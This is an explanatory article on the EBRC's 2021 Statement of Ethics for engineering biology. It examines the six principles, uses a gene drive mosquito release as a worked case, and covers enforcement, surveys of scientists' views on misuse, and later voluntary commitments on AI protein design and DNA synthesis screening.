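# Becky Mackelprang and the Guiding Ethical Principles for Engineering Biology Research

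## The 2021 paper, its authors and the need it answered

*Guiding Ethical Principles in Engineering Biology Research* is a four-page article by Rebecca (Becky) Mackelprang, Emily Aurand and 14 colleagues. ACS Synthetic Biology published it on 12 May 2021 as a Viewpoint, a format for opinion and commentary (volume 10, pages 907–910). In it, the authors issue and explain a Statement of Ethics for engineering biology as members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US non-profit partnership of researchers, companies and government partners. The core of the Statement is six principles, beginning with public benefit and ending with open communication with the people whom research may affect. The Statement is EBRC's collective position, while the explanations around it are the joint work of the 16 authors, with no passage credited to an individual.

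### Engineering biology and its hazards

Engineering biologists design and make organisms or parts of them, such as enzymes, gene networks and cells. These may be entirely new or altered versions of something found in nature. The field is close to what many people call synthetic biology, and Kuiken (2022) treats the two names as near-synonyms in *Synthetic/Engineering Biology*, a briefing for the US Congress. It counts as engineering mostly because of its methods, which EBRC (2019) described as a biology-based "toolkit" that relies on abstraction, standardisation and automated construction. There is no sharp boundary between the field and older genetic engineering, and Kuiken warns that this can complicate federal oversight.

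The malaria drug artemisinin is a good example. It comes from sweet wormwood, a plant long used in Chinese medicine. Jay Keasling's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, put wormwood genes into yeast so that the yeast produces a precursor, which chemists can convert into the drug. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago and one of the paper's authors, visited the laboratory in the field's early years. She recalled Keasling holding up prototype pills and promising to cure malaria for 75 cents in a December 2020 interview for the podcast EBRC In Translation, titled *Bioethics and Flesh-Eating Worms w/ Laurie Zoloth*.

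Researchers can engineer yeast to make a medicine, which suggests that somebody could also engineer a microbe to make something harmful. Knowledge and tools that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends are called dual use. Biosafety is protection against accidents, such as an engineered organism escaping from a laboratory, while biosecurity is protection against people who misuse biology on purpose. In *The Ethical Issues in Engineering Biology*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Zoloth (2019) traced concerns about both accidents and misuse to 1972, when researchers first altered the bacterium E. coli. Some people then feared runaway mutations that might cause cancer, and others asked whether anyone could make weapons this way.

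In biosecurity, a biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or designs molecules or other biological systems. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a talk by a researcher at RAND Europe (Zakaria, 2026), describes these models as dual-use. They could speed up work on drugs and vaccines that once took years of experiments, but people could also repurpose them to develop new pathogens or evade existing countermeasures. Building a design often means ordering DNA from a company. Synthesis screening is the check that makers of synthetic DNA and RNA run on what a customer orders and who the customer is. The gene synthesis industry had its own code of conduct before EBRC wrote the Statement. According to BioNews' *First synthetic biology code of conduct launched*, the International Association of Synthetic Biology drew it up in response to fears that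 someone could turn ordered DNA into a biological warfare agent.

The 2021 paper mentions neither AI nor screening.

### EBRC and the sixteen authors

The US National Science Foundation funded the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), an academic research centre, for ten years. When the grant ended, the centre's members founded EBRC (in 2016, according to the encyclopedia entry *Engineering Biology Research Consortium*). SynBERC had few ways of admitting newcomers, and EBRC says it set out to fix this with a nomination process open to academic and industrial members from the United States and abroad. Working groups of members steer its activity in research roadmapping, education, security, and policy and international engagement.

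Four of the paper's authors worked for EBRC: Mackelprang, Aurand, Jeffrey "Clem" Fortman and Douglas Friedman, who was the corresponding author. The other twelve came from different fields. Andrew Ellington, Farren Isaacs and June Medford are laboratory biologists, Richard Murray is an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, and Vincent Noireaux works in a physics department. R. Alta Charo taught law at the University of Wisconsin. Jason Delborne and Megan Palmer study how science and society interact, and Zoloth is a scholar of religion and ethics. Roel Bovenberg worked at both the University of Groningen and the Dutch company DSM, and James Diggans worked for Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA to order. Kathryn Brink was a doctoral student at Rice University and co-hosted the podcast on which Zoloth told the malaria story.

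Despite that variety, Bovenberg was the only author with an address outside the United States, although the authors hope an international community will adopt their principles. None of them signed on behalf of a patient group, an environmental organisation or a community living near a field trial.

The order of the names reveals little about who did what. Mackelprang is listed first and Friedman, the senior author, last, with the 14 others between them in alphabetical order. Reading the paper as a statement of Mackelprang's personal ethics would be a mistake.

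The US Department of Homeland Security supported all four authors on EBRC's staff, and the National Science Foundation gave further support to two of them, Aurand and Friedman. Other authors had grants from the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the Welch Foundation. The paper includes the usual notice that its views are not the official policy of Homeland Security. The department also supported the workshop that EBRC advertised in *Malice Analysis at Northwestern University* (2021), where young researchers would learn to look for malicious uses of their own projects. The authors declared no competing financial interest, although Bovenberg and Diggans worked for companies active in the field.

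### Mackelprang's path to the security programme

Mackelprang earned a PhD in plant biology at Berkeley, then stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher in science communication. In 2019 she worked at the environmental magazine Ensia on a Mass Media Fellowship, an American Association for the Advancement of Science program that places scientists in newsrooms. The magazine's profile of her, *Becky Mackelprang*, describes a scientist who was leaving laboratory work and hoped to use plant biotechnology to make agriculture more sustainable, but it does not mention biosecurity.

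She then joined EBRC as a science policy postdoctoral scholar. By April 2022 she was working on DNA orders, compiling and editing EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), the consortium's Security Working Group's recommendations for updated federal guidance. She is now Director for Security Programs and, according to EBRC's staff profile *Becky Mackelprang*, leads the consortium's security work and the development of its recommendations on synthesis screening and on the security implications of AI in engineering biology. The speaker biographies in the National Academies' *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (2026) give the same title and career in almost identical words. They are probably the same text, and so weak independent confirmation, but they show that the title was current in 2026.

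### When and how EBRC produced the Statement

The Statement is older than the paper. Its full text appears in EBRC's *Philip Ferro* (2020), an archive page of the consortium's website from November 2020. ACS Synthetic Biology received the manuscript on 29 March 2021 and published it six weeks later. The article gave the Statement a citable publication and added a commentary.

How the text came about is much less clear. Mackelprang and colleagues write only that EBRC used "a collaborative and iterative process", and they thank the many members who gave direction and feedback. The consortium's web pages on the Statement give no date of adoption and no account of a vote. Members had some say, but the published documents don't show whether they approved the final wording or argued over it. This matters a little because the Statement commits EBRC to "transparent, democratic self-governance".

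### The case for a statement

Engineering biology has many tools and applications, which change quickly and raise ethical and social concerns. Laws and treaties address some of these concerns, but Mackelprang and colleagues write that "government policies alone cannot and should not be the only guide" for the decisions researchers face now and will continue to face. The field includes ethicists and social scientists as well as bench scientists, and the authors want it to draw on all of them to build some consensus. Written principles would provide a framework for their discussions.

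The "cannot" in that sentence is easier to defend than the "should not". Nobody can foresee every problem in a field that moves this quickly, as the authors point out, and legislators can hardly write rules for techniques that do not exist yet. Later events in Britain fit this pattern. BioNews' *The ethics of engineering biology*, a report on a workshop of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, found that development was running ahead of regulation and public awareness, and cited neural organoids (small laboratory-grown models of brain tissue) as an example of a product that no regulation covered.

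The paper offers less support for the "should not." It comes closest to giving a reason near the end, where the authors expect that good communication from researchers will let officials keep up with the field without imposing undue regulation. That is a preference for light rules, and a sceptic will notice that some of the people expressing it would have to obey heavier ones. The authors limit the claim by calling the Statement a supplement to policy and regulation and by telling researchers to work within the law.

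Zoloth had been sharper two years earlier, answering with a plain yes when the House subcommittee asked whether engineering biology on plants and microbes needs any governance. Zoloth testified that guidelines leave open who will enforce them, so academic norms need state regulation behind them. Zoloth's models were the boards that review research on human subjects and animals, where professional norms and legal duties work together. Zoloth also wanted public engagement to be compulsory in every publicly funded project, ideally from the start, with trade unions, parent-teacher associations and religious groups taking part. The 2021 paper encourages such engagement but does not require it. The two documents are consistent if the Statement supplies only the norms in a system that also relies on law.

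The paper expresses confidence in its in-house ethicists, but such work needs money. The Human Genome Project spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. In the same testimony, Zoloth told the subcommittee that scholars from outside the sciences had been welcome in engineering biology from the beginning, but their part had been "largely informal, and largely unfunded". A field that means to rely on these scholars to examine itself has to fund them, and the Statement comes with no budget.

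### Precedents and "prudent vigilance"

Mackelprang and colleagues place their Statement in a series of cases where scientists examined their own work. The oldest is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and had agreed to pause some of the experiments. They met at Asilomar to decide how the work could resume, and settled on containment measures that grew stricter with the estimated risk. In 2015 a smaller group met in Napa, California, to discuss genome editing, and afterwards urged colleagues not to attempt heritable changes in human patients while the wider debate continued. In 2017 a group of gene drive researchers published guiding principles for their field. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population.

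Paul Berg and David Baltimore signed both the Asilomar summary and the Napa article, and Charo signed the Napa article and the EBRC paper. The Asilomar and Napa groups each dealt with one technique and could discuss particular experiments, but EBRC was writing for a whole field, from enzymes to ecosystems. The principles in its Statement are therefore general, and none of them rules out a particular experiment.

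The list omits a more similar text, the *Statement of Principle* (2019) of GP-write, an international project to synthesise large genomes. Under that statement, a scientist whose research violates a fundamental principle should lose good standing and any place in the project's working groups and leadership, a penalty the project could impose.

The paper's other precursor is a government report. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a self-replicating bacterial cell with a synthetic genome, and President Obama gave his bioethics commission six months to study the field. The commission reported that December. Its chair, Amy Gutmann, wrote in *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology* (2011) that the members agreed unanimously that synthetic biology did not need new regulation, a new oversight body or a moratorium at that time. They also agreed that existing federal agencies should coordinate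 an ongoing review of the field's risks, benefits and moral objections as it matured. The commission called this policy "prudent vigilance".

Some commentators read it as permission to proceed without limits. Gutmann rejected that reading and described a middle course between unlimited research and waiting until every risk is known and neutralised. Prudent vigilance means assessing likely benefits together with safety and security risks, both before and after a project, and revising earlier decisions when new information comes in. It was based on a rule the commission called regulatory parsimony, which allows only as much oversight as justice, fairness, security and safety require. On dual use, Gutmann wrote that the risk of malevolent use is generally not enough by itself to justify limits on intellectual freedom.

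Mackelprang and colleagues adopt the idea of prudent vigilance but shift some of the work away from government. The commission had addressed many of its 18 recommendations to the federal government and wanted the Executive Office of the President to lead a review of existing oversight powers. In the 2021 paper, prudent vigilance depends on researchers and social scientists taking part in governance and telling policymakers where the science is heading. Mackelprang and colleagues argue that government needs this help more than ever after 11 years of rapid development. Gutmann's version also included mechanisms for limiting the use of a technology when the assessment calls for it, but the paper's short account of the report does not include them.

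## What the six principles ask of researchers

In EBRC's *Statement of Ethics in Engineering Biology Research*, each of the six principles is a single clause following the words "practitioners of engineering biology shall". Most of the detail is in the short commentary that Mackelprang and colleagues add to each principle. EBRC wants researchers to think about ethics from the first design of a project until the product is in use.

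A gene drive project is a useful test case because *Guiding Ethical Principles for Engineering Biology Research* names gene drives as something that may affect whole populations and ecosystems. Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that a team in East Africa has given mosquitoes a gene drive that stops them carrying malaria parasites, and wants to release some near a group of villages. Real researchers are working towards this. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports that Dickson Lwetoijera of Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute described the same aim at a scientific conference in Arusha.

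### Benefit and harm

Researchers should aim for products or processes that do some good for people, society or the environment. Mackelprang and colleagues count knowledge as valuable in itself, and they add that basic research helps the field make useful things later. Otherwise the principle, taken literally, would exclude a lot of laboratory science, which doesn't aim at a product. Counting knowledge is fair to basic research, but it means the principle excludes very little, since almost any competent experiment produces knowledge. They don't say how large a benefit has to be or who has to receive it. They also don't say whether a gain for people can make up for a loss to the environment, although the "or" seems to allow it.

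The mosquito team easily meets this requirement, since malaria infected about 212 million people in 2015 and killed roughly one person a minute (Emerson, James and colleagues, *Principles for gene drive research*, 2017).

Researchers must also weigh the benefits of their work against its potential harms. Mackelprang and colleagues include both unintended harm and research that gives somebody the capacity to do harm. Here they are at their most concrete, naming three duties:

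- consider the published standards of the field, such as those from the Napa meeting on genome editing
- work within the law
- keep up relationships with experts in bioethics and other disciplines who can advise as the work goes on

The verbs differ in strength, so a researcher has to obey the law but only has to "consider" a standard. "Guiding Ethical Principles for Engineering Biology Research" gives no method for comparing a benefit with a harm, and it doesn't specify who does the weighing or what follows if the harms are greater. Presumably the project should then change or stop.

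The mosquito team could consult Emerson and colleagues' principles, which call for ecological risk assessment and compliance with biosafety rules. (The 2021 paper credits these principles to gene drive researchers, but the signatories, initially 13 organisations, were sponsors and supporters of the research.) *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive for malaria vector control* explains that the team would apply to national regulators. These regulators work under laws that typically derive from treaties such as the Cartagena Protocol, on the safety of genetically modified organisms. The World Health Organization and two African bodies have also published voluntary guidance.

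A gene drive's main benefit and main hazard are still hard to weigh because both come from its ability to persist and spread. That ability could make it a cheap and lasting remedy, but also a mistake that nobody can undo. Roberts, Hackett and colleagues (2024), in *Taking stock*, see a tension between environmental regulation, which tends to limit exposure, and malaria control, which aims to spread the modified mosquitoes. They ask how to reconcile the two and leave the question open.

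### Equity and justice

The duty to build in equity and justice is the broadest of the six, covering education, research, development, policy and commercialisation, and both the choice of projects and how they are carried out. Mackelprang and colleagues explain only part of this duty, asking researchers to think about future uses of their inventions and which populations may or may not benefit. Researchers can learn this by consulting the people they hope to serve, along with NGOs, medical professionals, governments and social scientists, and may then find ways to make a product accessible to more communities.

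The commentary does not discuss people harmed by an invention. Aravind Paleri and Hens (2023), in *Beyond the Organism versus Machine Dichotomy*, a review of 39 publications on the ethics of synthetic biology, point out that yeast that makes a precursor of artemisinin has hurt farmers who make a living growing wormwood, the drug's older source. A laboratory that considered only who could get the medicine would overlook these farmers. Synthetic vanillin raises the same problem for poor farmers who produce vanilla.

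In that review, 22 publications discussed safety, security or unpredictability, while 11 discussed how applications might affect justice and equity. EBRC was right to give equity its own principle. But neither the Statement nor the commentary defines equity or justice, and a researcher could reasonably take either term to mean equal access, priority for the worst off or compensation for those who lose out.

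A gene drive does well on access because it would protect people whether or not they can pay. The harder questions concern who has the expertise and who bears the risk. Roberts and colleagues list new laboratories in Uganda and Burkina Faso, and report that the first transgenic mosquito made in Africa came from the Ifakara institute. They also write that countries with a heavy disease burden need much more capacity in science, ethics and regulation. Mosquitoes can cross borders, so a release may also affect people in a country that never received an application for it.

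### Open results

Mackelprang and colleagues say researchers should try to share the results of early-stage research and development openly, because shared basic results speed up the whole field. They think academics already communicate such results well, so they encourage industrial researchers to share more of their discoveries that concern general knowledge. This is a mild request, because each company can decide for itself what counts as general.

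"Guiding Ethical Principles for Engineering Biology Research" does not define where the early stage ends or mention patents. Ten of the publications in Aravind Paleri and Hens's review discussed patenting at length, and eight expressed the fear that it would create cartels or monopolies. More seriously, the principle has no exception for results that would be dangerous to publish.

The sponsors of gene drive research also want broad data sharing to be normal practice, and a working group in the forum they set up studied a public registry of projects. According to Roberts and colleagues, members were still discussing six years later whether the field needs further standards of transparency. The mosquito team would therefore know that it should publish, but not how much or when.

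### Freedom of inquiry and informed consent

One principle protects both researchers' freedom to choose their questions and research participants' right to give or refuse consent. Mackelprang and colleagues limit this freedom to work done "within legal and ethical bounds", which is somewhat circular in a document meant to help set the ethical bounds. They are firmer about consent, which participants must give affirmatively and without any coercion. Where the law does not entitle participants to accurate, timely and detailed information, researchers must hold themselves to a higher standard. They are also encouraged to help regulators write that standard into law, which is one of the few places where the paper favours more regulation.

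They don't say who counts as a participant, and a gene drive makes that the main difficulty. Kolopack and Lavery (2017), in *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes*, a work the 2021 paper cites, argue that living near a release does not by itself make someone a research subject. On their account, researchers may need consent when they

- take blood or other clinical data
- ask people to fill in surveys
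- use a home as a recorded site for releasing or collecting mosquitoes

Requiring it from everybody nearby would, they argue, misrepresent what consent is for and could block important science.

Many residents disagree. When a company planned to release genetically modified mosquitoes in Florida in 2016, "No Consent" signs went up around the site and almost 170,000 people signed a petition about the plan, even though those mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive. In the East African case, a family can refuse to give blood samples, but neither that family nor its neighbours can opt out of the mosquito release.

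### Communication with the people affected

Because consent covers so few of the villagers, most of them depend on the last principle, under which researchers support open communication with anyone their work might affect. Mackelprang and colleagues mention several models, from community consultation to "free, prior, and informed consent", without choosing one. At a minimum, they write, people have a right to accurate and timely information about applications that may affect them or the places where they live, and nobody should prevent them from voicing questions and concerns. They also recommend two-way communication and even collaboration as beneficial for everyone, but they do not give communities a right to decide.

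Some of the works they cite go further. George, Kuiken and Delborne (2019), in *Articulating ‘free, prior and informed consent’ (FPIC) for engineered gene drives*, warn that such consent could become a mere consultation in which communities have little power. They want repeated, community-level consent and shared power over the technology's development. Delborne also co-wrote the 2021 paper with 15 others, so the group knew of the stronger position. The minimum may be what all of them could accept.

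*Mice Against Ticks* (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019) describes a stronger form of engagement, in a project to reduce Lyme disease on the islands of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard by releasing mice with heritable immunity. Residents could not opt out of the effects, so the team treats the decision as a matter of "civic governance rather than informed consent". In 2016 the scientists took a range of technical options to public meetings before developing any of them. Because of that engagement, they chose to use only DNA from the local mouse species if possible, and therefore no gene drive. Residents also pointed out possible ecological effects that the scientists had missed. Each island's board of health later appointed a steering committee that included a vocal sceptic, according to *Driving towards ecotechnologies*.

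The islands had town meetings and boards of health to build on. Elsewhere it may be less clear who can speak for a community. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* records that an African expert workshop preferred the term "community agreement" to "consent" because consent suggests individual rights and clinical trials. But *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* found that current guidelines give no clear framework for seeking a community's acceptance. The mosquito team could meet EBRC's minimum by holding honest, well-attended meetings and still not know what to do if a village said no.

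### Where the principles collide

If the team publishes the design of a working gene drive, other laboratories could check it and improve its safety, but somebody could also adapt it to spread a harmful trait. The principle on sharing supports publication, while the duty to weigh harms may be a reason for withholding part of the design.

In *The ethics of synthetic biology research and development*, Smith (2020) suggests forbidding the spread of truly dangerous end products, such as instructions for building a microbial weapon, but keeping basic research open by default because nobody can predict its uses. EBRC's limit to "early-stage" results could work in a similar way, though Mackelprang and colleagues never explain it like that. It would not always work, since an early result can already be hazardous. The wider literature has not settled the matter. Seven publications in Aravind Paleri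 and Hens's review called for an "ethics of knowledge" to govern what scientists produce and share, while three warned that such a system could be as alarming as the dangers it was meant to prevent.

The other conflict is between freedom of inquiry and community objection. It arises if regulators approve the release but the villages oppose it. Read literally, the principles seem to let the team go ahead, because its work is legal and the villagers have been informed and heard. A more sensible reading is that freedom to investigate a question does not include freedom to alter other people's surroundings. Mackelprang and colleagues want a climate in which people can act on ethical concerns, but they don't say who should act or whether an objection can stop a project.

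According to Moloo (2018), a critic of gene drives, 196 countries had already agreed at a UN conference that organisations must seek the free, prior and informed consent of potentially affected communities before a release. Moloo complained that nobody had spelled out what this meant, but even a vague consent requirement is stronger than a right to information.

Neither the Statement nor the commentary ranks the principles or gives a rule for deciding between them.

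### Two older lists

EBRC's list overlaps heavily with the five principles of the 2010 presidential commission, which Gutmann explained, and with the four principles of biomedical ethics. The four biomedical principles, from a textbook Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979, are beneficence (do good), nonmaleficence (do no harm), justice, and respect for autonomy, meaning people's freedom to make informed choices.

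| EBRC, 2021 paper | Presidential commission, 2010 | Biomedical ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Seek benefit | Public beneficence | Beneficence |
| Weigh benefits against harms | Responsible stewardship | Nonmaleficence, balanced with beneficence |
| Equity and justice | Justice and fairness | Justice |
| Share early-stage results | No separate principle | No separate principle |
| Freedom of inquiry and informed consent | Intellectual freedom and responsibility | Respect for autonomy |
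| Open communication with those affected | Democratic deliberation | No separate principle |

EBRC's clearest addition to the commission's principles is the duty to share results. It also names informed consent, which is not among the commission's five headings. EBRC writes its duties for researchers, while the commission wrote largely for government and society.

Some of the commission's ideas are weaker in EBRC's list or missing from it. The commission's principle of stewardship extends to future generations and nonhuman species, while EBRC refers only to "the environment". The commission's idea of fairness includes burdens and risks as well as benefits, so it would cover the wormwood growers. Democratic deliberation requires more than communication, because citizens take part in decisions and reopen them when new information arrives. The commission also preferred minimal regulation and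 presumed that the risk of misuse alone rarely justifies limits on research. People may dislike those presumptions, but they help to decide hard cases, and EBRC's list has no equivalent.

Unlike the biomedical list, EBRC's list has no separate duty to do no harm and includes harm only as something to weigh. Smith would defend this choice, arguing that a literal ban on harm would stop nearly all innovative biomedical research. The biomedical list also has a weakness in this field, because autonomy applies to individuals, while a gene drive affects everyone in an area at once.

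### Whether a guide needs a ranking

Mackelprang and colleagues intend the principles to "guide and frame discussions", and a defender can reply that principles for discussion don't need a ranking. This reply has some merit, because the field runs from enzymes in a tube to mosquitoes in the wild, and any fixed order would give bad answers in some cases. If avoiding harm always came first, remote risks could stall harmless work, and if openness always came first, a laboratory might publish something it shouldn't. Beauchamp and Childress do not rank their principles either, and expect people to balance them case by case.

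Critics have attacked that approach for decades. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* recounts an objection from the philosophers Clouser and Gert that the four principles have no systematic relationship and are "not guides to action" when they conflict, only names for things worth considering. *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* gives a reply from Beauchamp and Childress's side to a different objection, that medical principles do not belong in other fields. The reply is that the principles are the most general norms of a morality people already share, so they also apply to engineering. This is a decent argument for having such a list, but it does not help anyone choose between principles that conflict.

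Smith's own conclusion depends on that choice. After applying the four principles to synthetic biology, Smith writes that resolving a conflict between justice and benefit depends largely on which the judge values more. Smith ranks justice below beneficence and concludes that society should support the field without strict regulation. Someone who put justice first could follow the same steps and reach a different conclusion. For artemisinin, Smith's ranking favours making the drug with yeast if that does more good overall, while the opposite ranking would mean addressing the growers' losses first.

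The defence is partly right. A list can make a team ask questions early, while the answers can still change the design, as happened with the mice. It helps much less when everyone has asked the questions and they still disagree. A ranking may not be the best remedy, since a rule about who decides, and at what stage, would help the villages and the mosquito team more. EBRC also makes the defence harder by writing "shall" and tying researchers' good standing to the principles, because researchers whose standing is at stake need to know which duty takes priority when two conflict.

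Gene drive research offers a rough test of unranked principles, since it has worked under its own set since 2017. Roberts and colleagues found high levels of alignment with those principles, and more effort on engagement than on perhaps any other principle. Three of the four people who wrote the principles also co-wrote the review, so it is partly a self-assessment. Even so, it lists unfinished work on accountability, on whom to engage and over how wide an area, and on the tension between spread and risk. The field made much more progress where researchers had to do more of something, such as engagement, than where someone had to make a choice.

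Other critics object that such lists have no force behind them. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the 2010 report "fundamentally empty", Wadman reported in *US report sets ground rules for artificial life*. Ebright blamed its pairing of intellectual freedom with minimal regulation, and wanted compulsory local review of projects and national review of the most worrying ones. A coalition of 58 environmental, public interest and religious groups also wrote to the commission in protest, according to Friends of the Earth's *Groups Criticize Presidential Commission’s Recommendations on Synthetic Biology* (2010). John Arras, responding for the commission in a University of Virginia news item, said it was highlighting risks, not dismissing them, and asking the government to watch for gaps in oversight. The bioethicist Greg Kaebnick agreed that review should be continuous, but thought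 the commission was too relaxed about near-term dangers.

EBRC is a consortium and cannot pass laws, so Ebright's complaint applies to it less directly. The ethicist Paul Root Wolpe's criticism of the 2010 report fits better. In *Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues*, he praised the report as a template but found that it hardly specified the ethical problems of synthetic biology. The 2021 commentary has the same fault, since it names gene drives and human germline editing but analyzes neither.

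Smith objects from the opposite side that training every researcher to watch constantly for misuse, and expecting them to do it, would take time from science and probably change little. Evidence from laboratories might settle some of this, but Aravind Paleri and Hens found no systematic study of the ethical issues that synthetic biologists face in their daily work. In *The view of synthetic biology in the field of ethics*, a 2024 review of 58 papers, Kurtoğlu, Yıldız and Arda call for codes written especially for practice. Writing such a code would first require finding out which of these conflicts researchers actually face.

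## Security and compliance in the Statement

None of EBRC's six principles is about security. The words "security", "misuse" and "weapon" do not occur in any of them, and the nearest thing to a rule against misuse is the duty to weigh benefits against harms. EBRC turns to misuse only in the paragraph after the list. There it tells researchers to be aware of possible misuses of their work and to communicate them. It adds that appropriate safeguards "shall be implemented" to prevent outcomes such as:

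- the development of biological or chemical weapons
- environmental damage from the accidental release of certain engineered organisms
- the use of engineering biology to perpetuate social inequalities

Only the weapons item is plainly a security problem. A laboratory can guard against escapes with containment and against theft with locks, but it is hard to say what would safeguard against inequality, or how "safety and security best practices" would help. The item on accidents covers only inadvertent release, so a team that released gene drive mosquitoes on purpose would have to turn to the six principles for guidance.

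The phrase "shall be implemented" also doesn't specify who has to act, so a student, the head of the laboratory and the university could each assume that someone else is responsible. Nor does the Statement specify to whom misuses must be communicated. This matters because a warning to a biosafety officer is useful, while a detailed public account of how to misuse a method could help someone do it.

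Mackelprang and colleagues say much less about misuse in their commentary. Apart from one phrase about the capacity to cause harm, they write about harm in general or unintended harm. The word "security" appears twice, both times in a list of types of expert. This is surprising, given that the paper's four staff authors had funding from Homeland Security. The most likely explanation is a division of labour, since EBRC had a separate working group on security, and some of that group's members published their own article nine months later.

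### Good standing without a judge

EBRC writes that researchers have to follow the principles "in order to remain in good-standing in the community". That community is the whole field, which has no membership list and no way to expel anyone. EBRC names no body to judge a breach, no complaints procedure and no penalty, whereas GP-write could at least remove an offender from its working groups. Colleagues would presumably impose any sanction informally, by declining to collaborate or send students, and the accused researcher would have nowhere to appeal.

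EBRC leaves enforcement to others and relies on awareness of the principles, bioethics training, published best practices and self-governance. It also supports "appropriate public and State oversight and review", so the Statement is not an argument against regulation.

Critics of self-governance doubt that norms change much when nobody enforces them. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (2026), Jason Gammack, who heads the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, argues for a law requiring synthesis screening, with audits and real consequences. Many DNA companies have agreed on a common way to screen orders and have asked one another to comply. But screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer, and one careless provider can undo the work of all the others. Ansa would benefit from a rule that burdened less careful competitors,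 but that doesn't make Gammack's argument wrong. The signatories of an open letter in GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, also want Congress to make screening compulsory, even though many of the largest companies already screen voluntarily.

The reply is that norms can guide choices the law leaves open. *How Do Molecular Systems Engineering Scientists Frame the Ethics of Their Research?* (da Silva, Blasimme and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from a biophysics professor whose laboratory was building robots that run on living heart cells. The best cells came from newborn rats, but a student refused to kill baby rats to drive a robot, so the laboratory switched to other cells. The professor described the change as a result of the student's conscience and did not mention a regulator. Norms may also expose problems. The Institute for Protein Design's *Results from our summit on responsible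 AI* argues that voluntary commitments can set community standards and create an obligation to report concerns.

The objection is stronger for some harms than for others. If nine in ten laboratories think harder about who will benefit from their work, most of the gain is achieved even if the tenth ignores the question. With weapons, the tenth laboratory may be the only one that matters. Self-governance is therefore weakest against weapons, the first harm on EBRC's list, and EBRC's support for state oversight is most needed there.

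### What scientists make of ethics and misuse

How well norms work also depends on whether researchers think the norms apply to them. Da Silva and colleagues interviewed 24 scientists in molecular systems engineering, a neighbouring field that builds things like synthetic cells and responsive materials. They sent 65 invitations, starting in the month EBRC's paper came out, and held the interviews between June 2021 and August 2022. Ten of the scientists worked in the United States and the rest in Europe. The interviews averaged 45 minutes, and two researchers coded the transcripts until they agreed.

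Many of the scientists equated ethics with following regulations, or with safety and reproducible results. Many thought ethics became relevant only with animal experiments or clinical trials, and described their own work as too early or not really about living things. One chemistry professor said that "nothing that we do actually raises any ethical concerns", because the only living things whose DNA the group altered were bacteria. Others left ethics to experts. EBRC asks researchers to consider ethics from the first design of a project, when many of these scientists thought it premature. Its principles are also meant to supplement regulation, so they will have little influence on scientists who think ethics requires nothing more than compliance.

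The study can't show how common these views are. Most participants came from the physical sciences and engineering, nearly all worked in universities or public laboratories, and all were in wealthy countries. Da Silva and colleagues also acknowledge that, as bioethicists, they may understand ethics differently from the scientists they studied. They recommend teaching ethics as more than compliance and bringing ethicists into projects while scientists are still writing the grant application.

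Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) examine misuse more closely in *Unmet Expectations*. Megan Palmer was also an author of EBRC's 2021 paper. In early 2022 they surveyed 127 life scientists at one American research university, all working in laboratories that manipulate DNA or RNA. Most participants answered questions about only one kind of risk, reporting how often they considered it in their own laboratory and how often they thought a typical scientist in their field should consider it.

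| Risk | Considered it at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should | Had formal training on it | Felt at least slightly responsible for it, unofficially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 7 of 25 | 70% | 71% |
| Deliberate misuse | 2 of 31 | 13% | 82% |
| Release of information that others could misuse | 8 of 28 | 7% | 93% |

These scientists already accept the norm that EBRC wants to spread, but most of them don't follow it. Only seven participants thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of the risks. Another declaration of principles would probably not help them much, but training might.

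The groups were small, and nearly all the participants worked at low or moderate biosafety levels, where it may be reasonable to rarely think about weapons. Scientists in riskier fields may do better. An earlier Swiss study, *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, found the greatest awareness among people working with dangerous pathogens and among some synthetic biologists, who said they already considered biosecurity when designing experiments. Still, Greene and colleagues measured people against their own standard, and low risk doesn't explain why they fell short of it.

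Security may be easier to act on than ethics in general. Hey's *Mismatched and misaligned* reports interviews from 2022 with 16 people in American synthetic biology, five of whom worked in biosafety or biosecurity. Those five and two senior researchers thought that the usual American framework for studying the "ethical, legal and social implications" of science lacked enforcement power. Seven of the 16 said that they could act on biosafety and biosecurity concerns, but that the ethics framework was too diffuse. One junior researcher asked, "if I have an ethical question, who do I go to?", a question the Statement leaves unanswered.

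### Promises that somebody could check

In March 2024 a group of researchers who use AI to design new proteins issued a more specific statement, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*. It came out of a summit at the University of Washington the previous October. By April 2025 it had 186 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker. Mackelprang and her 2021 co-author Diggans are on a separate list of supporters.

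The statement begins with values much like EBRC's, among them equity, openness and benefit to society. It then sets out ten voluntary commitments, each with suggestions for carrying it out. The signatories promise to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that can show they follow industry-standard screening practices. An outsider could check this against a laboratory's invoices, without first having to decide what justice means. They also promise to

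- evaluate their software for safety and security risks, and limit its release if they can't resolve a serious one
- review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings
- report concerning research practices

The protein designers also have a rule for when openness could cause harm, a question EBRC left unresolved. They keep systems open by default, restrict access only to those with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks", and disclose those risks to "appropriate audiences". They add that nobody should exaggerate a risk to justify limiting open science. The rule is weak in that developers judge the risks of their own software.

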